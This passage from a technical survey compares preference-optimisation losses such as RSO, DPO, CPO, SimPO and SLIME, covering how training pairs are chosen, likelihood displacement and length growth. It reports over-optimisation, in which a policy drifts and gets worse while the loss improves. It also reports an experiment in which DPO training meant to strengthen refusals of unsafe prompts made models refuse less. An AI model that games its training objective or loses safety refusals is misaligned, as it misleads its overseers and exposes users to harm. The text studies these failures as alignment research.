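SLiC's loss is nearly the same as the hinge loss, with 1/η as its margin, but it uses raw log-probabilities instead of implied rewards and adds the SFT term. Liu and colleagues found that the SFT term made little difference and dropped it. At η = 0.05, the value they used, the pair in the worked example has a hinge loss of 0.75 and a logistic loss of 0.576. The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the gap in implied reward is constant until the gap reaches 20 and zero after that, whereas the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks gradually as the gap grows.

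Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC in two ways on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. One version used the human-labelled pairs directly. The other sampled eight summaries per post from the SFT model and used an 11-billion-parameter ranker to order them. In the direct version, the summaries kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspect this happened because other models had written the summaries in the human-labelled pairs. The sampled version converged reliably.

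They also compared SLiC with best-of-N fine-tuning. The ranker preferred the SFT model's summaries to the reference summaries 45.0% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples raised this to 65.4%, and SLiC on ranked samples raised it to 86.2%. These figures overstate SLiC's gains, because the same ranker had selected the training data and SLiC's summaries were longer (38 words against 28). Human raters still agreed on the order. Given four summaries of each of 100 posts, they chose SLiC's for 73% of posts and the best-of-eight model's for 5%. The rejected samples evidently contain information that best-of-N fine-tuning discards.

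### How RSO draws its pairs

Liu and colleagues kept SLiC's ranker but changed which samples it compares. RSO has six steps:

1. Train a ranker on human preference pairs. It reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B", and its probability for "A" estimates how likely people are to prefer the first.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Turn the ranker's comparisons into rewards. If the ranker gives a response a probability p of beating a randomly chosen baseline response, its reward is r = log(p/(1−p)).
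4. Accept each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. Continue until eight are in.
5. Group the eight into four pairs and let the ranker label a chosen and a rejected response in each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with the logistic loss or the hinge loss on implied rewards.

The ranker predicted 73% of held-out human choices on TL;DR and 70% on HH-RLHF. The table shows how β affects acceptance for three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 0.

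| Reward | Chance of beating the baseline | Accepted at β = 0.05 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.000000002 | 0.135 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | practically 0 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

The SFT model produces a response with probability π_ref(y|x), and RSO keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). The kept responses therefore follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β), which is the optimal policy from the DPO derivation. In the two-response example from that derivation, the better response had a reference probability of 0.2 and a reward of 1, the worse one had 0.8 and 0, and β was 1. RSO keeps the better response every time it is sampled and the worse one with probability 0.368. Out of all samples, it keeps a fraction 0.2 that are the better response and 0.294 that are the worse one, so the better response makes up 40% of those kept,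 which matches the formula.

As β approaches 0, RSO accepts only the response with the highest reward. It then removes that response from the pool and recomputes the maximum, so eight rounds yield the top eight of 64. Keeping only one response would be ordinary best-of-N. When β is very large, RSO accepts every response, which gives plain SFT samples. Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the ranker. Of the values they tried on TL;DR (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate, beating selection purely by reward (β = 0).

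In practice the kept responses only approximate samples from the optimal policy, because the procedure is exact only with an unlimited number of candidates. The SFT samples also came from a sharpened distribution, with a temperature of 0.7 and only the 40 likeliest tokens allowed at each step. Liu and colleagues set β = 0.5 for sampling but η = 0.05 in the loss. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that minimizes a loss with slope η is π_ref exp(r/η), which has a KL penalty ten times weaker than the policy RSO samples from.

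### Must the pairs come from the optimal policy?

Liu and colleagues justify rejection sampling with a statistical argument. Minimizing the loss estimates the optimal policy, so they say the pairs should come from that policy, or one as close to it as possible. Human preference pairs come from an unknown mixture of models, so they conclude that DPO's estimate is not a proper maximum-likelihood estimate. But they also note that the formula for human choices does not depend on how the responses were sampled.

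That independence undercuts the argument. Take three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 73%, and the first to the third 88%. The loss for each pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and the same three rewards achieve this for every pair at once. Changing how often each pair appears therefore does not move the minimum, as long as the comparisons cover all the responses. Coverage matters because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out, DPO gets no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in a pair.

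Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. Covariate shift means that the training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs of interest, while the rule that produces the labels stays the same. If the model can represent that rule, ordinary maximum likelihood on the available data is optimal up to a constant factor, and its error shrinks in proportion to

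$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of labelled examples, and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much information an example from the training and the target distribution gives about the parameters. If the two distributions match poorly, more labels are needed, but the answer stays the same. The theorem assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, which a large neural network may not have. When the model is wrong, Ge and colleagues show that giving more weight to examples typical of the target distribution can work better.

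RSO's gain must therefore come from efficiency or from correcting a wrong model. Efficiency can explain only part of the gain, because the new pairs add no human judgements. The ranker learned from the same human pairs that DPO uses directly, so better sampling can only help the policy copy the ranker.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the policy is too rigid to express people's rewards, even though their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of the first response therefore always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward.

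Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is better by 1, so DPO fits βθ = 1. At β = 10, θ is 0.1 and the probabilities become 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The second response, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. If most comparisons are instead between the first two responses, DPO fits 2βθ = −1, the best response becomes the most likely and the expected reward rises to 2.02, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases. A real language model has billions of parameters but far more possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect it to be misspecified as well.

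The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail when users have different tastes. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising the share of one of three responses in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two.

Sampling better responses more often can help in such cases, but it can also reduce variety. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that when one response beats every other, some sampling distribution makes it the most probable, but no fixed distribution does so for every set of preferences. Their construction puts more weight on preferred responses. This extra weight can concentrate the policy on a few responses, and they prove a weaker version of this concentration result for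 DPO.

### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter policy on three kinds of pairs: the original human pairs, fresh samples from the SFT model labelled by the ranker, and samples accepted by RSO and labelled by the same ranker. PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, compared the outputs with the SFT target texts. In a separate test, human raters saw one output from each kind of training data side by side and chose the best. All figures are percentages. The raters' choices do not sum to 100 because some had no preference.

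| Loss | Pairs | TL;DR, automated | TL;DR, raters | HH-RLHF, automated | HH-RLHF, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Human | 67.7 | 21 | 24.0 | 15 |
| | Fresh SFT samples | 69.0 | 10 | 39.6 | 22 |
| | RSO samples | 71.9 | 48 | 41.0 | 31 |
| Hinge on implied rewards | Human | 66.6 | 21 | 22.9 | 13 |
| | Fresh SFT samples | 68.5 | 11 | 36.0 | 22 |
| | RSO samples | 70.8 | 46 | 38.6 | 33 |
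| Hinge on raw log-probabilities (SLiC) | Human | 60.5 | – | 15.7 | – |
| | Fresh SFT samples | 67.3 | – | 30.7 | – |
| | RSO samples | 69.3 | – | 32.6 | – |

RSO samples did best in every comparison, and the choice between the logistic and the hinge loss on implied rewards mattered little. On HH-RLHF, though, 15.6 of the 17 points that RSO gained over DPO in the automated test came from replacing human pairs with fresh samples, before the rejection step. On TL;DR, the total gain was only 4.1 points, and 2.8 of them came from rejection sampling.

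Switching to fresh samples changes three things at once: the responses come from the SFT model, each prompt has four pairs, and the labels come from a ranker 14 times the size of the policy. Liu and colleagues did not have people label the fresh samples or the ranker relabel the human pairs, so the results cannot separate the effects of these changes. The ranker's larger size does not fully explain the gain, because fresh samples still did better on HH-RLHF when the policy had 11 billion parameters, as many as the ranker. The automated win rates there were 52.8% for human pairs, 66.8% for fresh samples and 70.3% for RSO. On TL;DR, with the same policy size, all three were between 85 and 86%.

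The rejection step helped more in the human evaluation than in the automated ones. On TL;DR, raters chose RSO's responses almost half the time. They chose the model trained on fresh samples less often than the one trained on human pairs, the reverse of the automated ranking. On HH-RLHF, they favoured fresh samples over human pairs by 7 percentage points and RSO over fresh samples by 9. Average quality scores on a five-point scale were closer together. On TL;DR with the logistic loss, they were 3.84 for human pairs, 3.74 for fresh samples and 4.02 for RSO. The test was small, with 47 raters completing a median of 16 tasks each.

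RSO also had 64 samples to choose from, whereas the standard SFT-sample version had eight. When Liu and colleagues paired all 64 at random, the automated win rate on TL;DR was 68.8%. A knockout tournament among the 64, in which winners meet other winners, reached 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%. The tournament puts better responses into more pairs, but it does not sample from the optimal policy. Most of the rejection step's benefit on this task therefore seems to come from comparing better responses, whether or not they follow that policy's exact distribution.

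Best-of-N fine-tuning did worse, with RAFT scoring 53.8% on TL;DR and 25.0% on HH-RLHF, and ReST scoring 34.4% and 15.6%. Liu and colleagues ran only one round of ReST, although the method is designed for more than one.

### Choosing pairs from many samples

Later work has mostly skipped the random acceptance step. Researchers sample several responses from the model, score them, and label the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Taking more samples did not steadily improve the trained models and often made them worse.

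A formula from Pan and colleagues suggests one reason. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, then DPO's loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than y. If the chosen response is the best of N samples and the rejected one is the worst of another N, then π_w is proportional to π_ref F^(N−1) and π_l to π_ref (1−F)^(N−1). The implied reward at the optimum is therefore

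$$h(y) = \frac{N-1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)} + \text{constant}$$

With β = 0.1 and N = 5, a response better than 90% of the others should have an implied reward 88 higher than that of a median response. With N = 200, the gap should be about 4,400. Taking more samples at a fixed β therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) also proves that reward margins learned from best-of-N comparisons grow linearly with N. This fits the training curves of Xiao and colleagues, in which best-versus-worst pairs produced the lowest loss but not the best model, a sign of overfitting.

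To find better pairs, they drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions in the distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Moving the rejected response to one standard deviation above the mean lowered the win rate to 34.6%, so pairs can also be too similar.

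Their practical method rejects the worst of five random samples and chooses the best of all N. Performance rose with N, up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The method's rejected responses are therefore less bad than those in the pairing that performed best in the test.

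Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one. For each prompt, they took five responses of graded quality, written by other models, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different pairings. On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response while keeping the worst one as rejected raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the chosen one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever response they rejected. They also widened the reward gap by pairing the same chosen responses with worse rejected ones, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

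Both studies find that higher-quality chosen responses help, and that switching between clearly worse rejected responses changes the score by about 3 points. They disagree about near-ties, which lowered the score by more than 13 points in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues but did little harm in those of Pan and colleagues.

If the chosen response matters most, SFT on the best responses might be enough. In Pan and colleagues' test, it scored 35.8%, close to the 36.5% for DPO with best-versus-worst pairs. RAFT did much worse than the pairwise methods on TL;DR, but it trains the policy on its own samples. The responses in Pan and colleagues' test came from other models, so they could teach the policy to write responses it did not already produce. Samples from the policy were still useful as rejected responses. Mixing in 10% of such data raised DPO's score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen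 responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

Best-versus-worst selection remains in use, usually with filters. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese language model, had a judge model score several responses from each SFT model (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). For helpfulness data, they kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not learn to prefer longer responses. *BEACON* (2025) instead varies the number of samples for each prompt, using a stopping rule to determine when further sampling is no longer worthwhile.

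The exact score gap may matter little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests minimum gaps from one to five points in a method that repeats sampling and training. As the minimum rose, the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. A stricter filter also means fewer training updates and a different mix of responses, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gap. The researchers did not train on unfiltered pairs, so this comparison cannot show whether filtering helps.

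## Can the reference model be dropped, and what happens to the probabilities?

RSO's loss compares the policy with a reference model, as DPO and KTO do, while ORPO and CPL make no such comparison. Rearranging the DPO loss for a single pair shows what the reference model contributes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)] - m_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

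$$m_{\mathrm{ref}} = \beta\,[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)]$$

*SimPO* describes this last quantity as a margin that varies between pairs. In the worked pair, the margin is 0.1 × (−24 + 11) = −1.3. The policy's own term is 0.1 × (−20 + 12) = −0.8, which exceeds the margin by 0.5. The margin is negative because the chosen response is longer. Without the margin, the pair would be ranked wrongly, as it is under CPL.

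The reference model therefore corrects for length and records where the policy started. A method that drops it needs other ways to handle length and to keep the policy from drifting.

### CPO and SimPO

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) comes from machine translation. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) noticed that human reference translations are often worse than the output of good models. For translation into English, an automatic quality model scored the output of their starting model, ALMA-13B-LoRA, above the human reference 73% of the time. They therefore collected three translations of each sentence, from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA, and used two quality models to select the best as the chosen translation and the worst as the rejected one. Many rejected translations were good apart from a small flaw, such as a missing phrase.

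To remove the reference model from DPO, they replace it with one that gives every response the same probability, so its two terms cancel. (A model that picked each token at random would not work, because it would give longer responses lower probabilities.) They then add an SFT term to keep the policy close to the chosen translations. With $q_w$ and $q_l$ for the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

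$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,q_w - q_l\,]\big) - q_w\Big]$$

At β = 0.1, the contrast term for the worked pair is 1.171, the same as CPL's loss with γ = 1. The SFT term is 20, so it makes up most of the loss.

The table gives average scores from one of the two quality models.

| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 81.50 |
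| + SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| + CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

The same quality model had helped to select the training pairs, which could inflate CPO's scores. But four bilingual raters also scored CPO's output higher on 400 Chinese sentences, giving it an average of 5.16 out of 6, compared with 4.86 for the starting model. CPO's lead over DPO does not show that the reference model did harm, because DPO also improved significantly when the same SFT term was added to it.

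SimPO deals with length directly. It uses the mean log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin m:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{q_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{q_l}{|y_l|}\right] - m\right)\right]$$

With β = 2 and m = 0.5, the worked pair gives 2 × (−1.0 + 1.2) − 0.5 = −0.1 and a loss of 0.744. The chosen response has the higher mean log-probability, but the loss is above log 2 because the scaled difference of 0.4 is smaller than the margin. SimPO's β is much larger than DPO's because it multiplies the mean log-probability per token instead of the total. For a 20-token response, multiplying the mean by 2 is the same as multiplying the total by 0.1.

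The argument for this design is that a model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the chosen response had the higher mean log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. However, mean log-probability is only a rough guide to what a model will write, because ordinary sampling picks one token at a time and doesn't compare whole responses.

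Length normalisation matters more than the margin. For Mistral 7B after SFT, removing length normalisation lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Setting the margin m to 0 lowered the win rate to 16.8%. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% without length normalisation but only to 30.9% without the margin.

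The researchers also added each feature to DPO. Length normalisation raised DPO's win rate on the first model from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO, so most of SimPO's advantage there did not depend on dropping the reference model. On the instruction-tuned model, it lowered DPO's win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. A fixed margin made no difference on the first model and hurt performance on the second, which fits the view that DPO already has a margin for each pair.

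In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) derive SimPO by the same steps that lead to DPO, but start from CPL's objective, which is reward plus an entropy bonus. Strictly, these steps lead to CPO's contrast term. Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

### How a chosen response becomes less probable

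A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. That gap grows by 2 if the chosen response's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 1, but also if the chosen one's falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 3. In the second case, both responses become less likely, so other responses must become more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign when the probability shifts to responses about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic when it shifts to much worse ones.

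Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and is trained on a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". The table shows two possible results.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.693 |
| After, no displacement | 0.928 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.598 |
| After, displacement | 0.418 | 0.004 | 0.579 | 0.598 |

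"No" is about 118 times as probable as "Never" in both results, so DPO gives the two results the same loss, even though the most likely answer in the last row is now "Yes".

The first result would occur if training could adjust each answer's score separately, raising the score of "No" by 1 and lowering the score of "Never" by 1. But a language model computes the scores from shared features. Its last layer holds a vector for each token, and a token's score is the inner product of this vector with a hidden vector that represents the prompt. In this example, the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors, (0, 1). A step of length 2 leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and raises the score of "Yes" by 2, which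 produces the last row.

The vectors for "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, which cancels in the subtraction. The update therefore follows the difference between them, and an unrelated or opposite token can lie in that direction. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the chosen token loses more probability the more its vector overlaps with the rejected token's.

### From single tokens to refusals

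Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on one-word answers to statements, then trained them with DPO on a single prompt, repeating the DPO training with ten prompts for each pair of answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the average probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

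Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for displacement, because it also occurred with one prompt, one-token answers and no SFT.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the hidden vectors that the model computes at each token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, their score is

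$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - H_w\cdot H_w$$

UltraFeedback was divided into subsets by centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, and a separate model was trained on each. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose on the low-scoring subsets and fell on the high-scoring ones, with larger falls at higher scores.

Pal and colleagues, who proposed the DPO variant DPO-Positive, suggested instead that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few tokens have to change to turn one response into the other. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, edit distance did not predict which examples caused displacement. It may still matter in mathematics, where one token can decide whether an answer is right, as in 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5.

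In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but both models refused less often afterwards. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt from each model, marked refusals as preferable to compliance, and trained each model on its own pairs. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops were similar on test prompts.

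Both models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another made it less likely to refuse at all. Training only on pairs in which both responses complied caused the same problem. Sampling pairs from the model itself, which helped in the RSO experiments, can therefore do harm when the samples are too alike. When the researchers used human-labeled responses from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more probable and refusals did not decline.

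This test used only unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

### Four kinds of safeguard

A reference term does not prevent displacement. In DPO it is constant for each pair, so it changes the size of the update on the two responses but not its direction. All the refusal experiments above used a reference model.

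An SFT term raises the chosen response's probability directly. Adding one to DPO stopped the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusals further, but training on much more than 15% made them fall again. DPO-Positive also adds an SFT term, calibrated against the reference model.

On GSM8K, Llama-3 8B scored 46.3% after SFT. Further training lowered this to 38.7% with DPO and 31.5% with SimPO, whereas CPO and ORPO, which include an SFT term, reached 46.9% and 50.0%. An SFT term does not always prevent such a drop, since RRHF, a ranking loss that also has one, cut Mistral 7B's score from 28.1% to 4.8%. The term can also weaken preference learning, as the ORPO experiments suggested. Adding it to SimPO's loss for Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to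 41.4%.

A margin can help or hurt, depending on its form. SimPO's margin raises the target gap between chosen and rejected responses, and its logistic loss keeps widening the gap even after the policy reaches that target. As the margin m increased, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the chosen responses became less probable on average, and the win rate rose and then fell. A hinge loss such as SLiC's instead stops widening the gap once it reaches the margin.

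**A cap on the penalty** limits how hard the loss pushes down a response that is already improbable. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, do this by using the length-normalised probabilities P without taking logs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -P_w + P_l$$

The loss has no β and no margin. It pushes on a response's mean log-probability with a weight equal to P, so in the worked pair it pushes the chosen response up with a weight of 0.368 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.301. If $P_l$ fell to 0.01, the downward weight would also fall to 0.01. An improbable chosen response also gets only a weak push, which is a drawback because it has the most room to improve.

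In training runs with Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, the probability of chosen responses fell less under SimPER than under SimPO at any of the settings tested. After SFT and SimPER, Llama-3 8B scored 51.0% on GSM8K, nearly 20 points more than with SimPO. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain to this smaller drop in probability. That is plausible because the chosen response to a math problem is often the correct solution.

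SLIME, from Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combines several safeguards and has no reference model. Let Δ be the difference in mean log-probability between the chosen and the rejected response, and let t range over the tokens of the rejected response. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLIME}} = -\lambda_w\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|} \;+\; \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta)^p\big] \;+\; \max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big)$$

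where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). The first term is an SFT term. The second penalises the model for making tokens of the rejected response too improbable, since many of them are perfectly good words. The third widens the gap, but with less force once Δ passes the soft margin m_s = 1, and not at all beyond the hard margin m_h = 1.5. With the paper's other settings (λ_w = λ_l = 0.1, δ = 1.25, p = κ = 2.5), a rejected token with a probability of 30% adds 0.04 to the second term before averaging, and one with a probability of 1% adds 2.1. (The formula here follows the paper's appendix. Its main text uses total log-probabilities.)

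The next table compares the losses on the worked pair. Its last column is the upward push on the chosen response divided by the downward push on the rejected one. Both pushes are measured in the log-probability that each loss uses, which is the total for DPO and CPO and the mean for the others. The SLIME ratio is for the case where all tokens in the rejected response are equally probable.

| Loss | Value | Upward push ÷ downward push |
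|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 | 1.0 |
| SimPO | 0.744 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 21.171 | 15.5 |
| SimPER | −0.067 | 1.2 |
| SLIME | 1.282 | 1.1 |

Early in training, SimPER and SLIME behave much like DPO and SimPO. They differ from them mainly once the rejected response has become unlikely. CPO favours the chosen response throughout.

Afanasyev and Iov trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. SLIME did better than DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench for all three, and on Arena-Hard for two. SimPO sometimes did worse than SFT alone. With Gemma3-4B, its Arena-Hard win rate was 0.7%, compared with 7.6% after SFT and 13.1% with SLIME. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to a loss of probability for chosen responses, but they report only benchmark scores, not probabilities. They also ran DPO and SimPO at one fixed setting each, and a win rate close to zero could equally mean the setting suited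 SimPO badly. Their ablations on Gemma3-4B are more informative. Removing the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, more than removing any other part.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means the reward model's scores keep rising while response quality falls. A direct alignment method has no reward model to exploit, but its policy can also drift too far and get worse while the training loss improves.

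One cause is that datasets usually record a single choice for each pair. If the policy can fit every pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implied reward grows without limit, whatever the value of β. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big]$$

At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in the worked pair, so IPO would leave the gap there while DPO would keep widening it. In practice, having a target does not solve the problem. Çağatan and Akgün recount that Rafailov and colleagues, in a 2024 study of scaling laws, found that IPO degraded much as DPO and RLHF did when the policy moved far from the reference model. This happened at several model sizes, sometimes before the first pass through the data was complete.

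SimPO has no term that measures how far the policy drifts from the SFT model. In the original experiments the policy stayed fairly close anyway. The researchers attributed this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. The learning rate turned out to be important. After users reported that a released SimPO model had got worse at other tasks, the researchers retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates. The table gives the scores in percent. The GSM8K and MMLU (general knowledge) prompts contain no worked examples.

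| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest rate gave the best chat score but lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. An evaluation limited to chat benchmarks would not have shown this drop. Gemma-2-9B-it, trained at similar rates, kept its scores on both tests, so the risk also depends on the model.

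Çağatan and Akgün found a more severe version of the problem when they trained a small model, Pythia-1B, with SimPO to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work for DPO, every SimPO run over-optimised, with extreme drops in log-probability, and a larger margin made this worse. SimPO performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They conclude that reference-free methods need extra safeguards, and that a low learning rate can act as one.

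Their main experiments tested whether the entropy bonus behind SimPO's derivation could replace the KL penalty in online training. These runs used a reward model and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic. With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised at that rate, and the 2.8-billion model did so even at rates 10 to 20 times lower. The 2.8-billion model did not beat its SFT version with any of six bonus sizes. The 1-billion model trained well at 10⁻⁷, but it did equally well without the bonus.

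The KL penalty measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, while the entropy bonus depends only on the policy. Suppose the policy writes a 20-token response with a log-probability of −20. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.2 if the reference model's log-probability for that response is −24, but 2.0 if it is −60. The entropy bonus is the same in both cases, so it cannot steer the policy away from text to which the reference model gives very low probability.

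Each configuration ran only once, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more stable than the 2.8-billion one, so some of the differences may be noise. The results also do not carry over directly to SimPO, which trains on fixed responses and so cannot generate new text during training to exploit a reward model. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that in offline training, the fixed data and the margin partly replace the reference model.

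### Longer responses

Direct alignment can also make a model wordier. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a longer response contributes more terms to each update. If people or automatic judges tend to choose longer responses, the policy can learn to widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses by favoring length.

SimPO's length normalisation reduces one sign of this. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and mean log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with it. The lengths of the responses that the models generate follow a different pattern. The table shows the average increase in answer length on AlpacaEval 2 relative to each starting model.

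| Starting model | DPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | +62% | +25% | +61% | +104% |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | +46% | +52% | +50% | +66% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | +8% | +13% | +21% | +31% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | −2% | −1% | −2% | −5% |

SimPO lengthened answers more than DPO did in three of the four cases. CPO, which does not normalise for length, roughly doubled answer length on both Mistral models. Removing length normalisation from SimPO made the instruction-tuned Mistral's answers 6% shorter but the other Mistral model's 26% longer, so the loss alone does not determine length.

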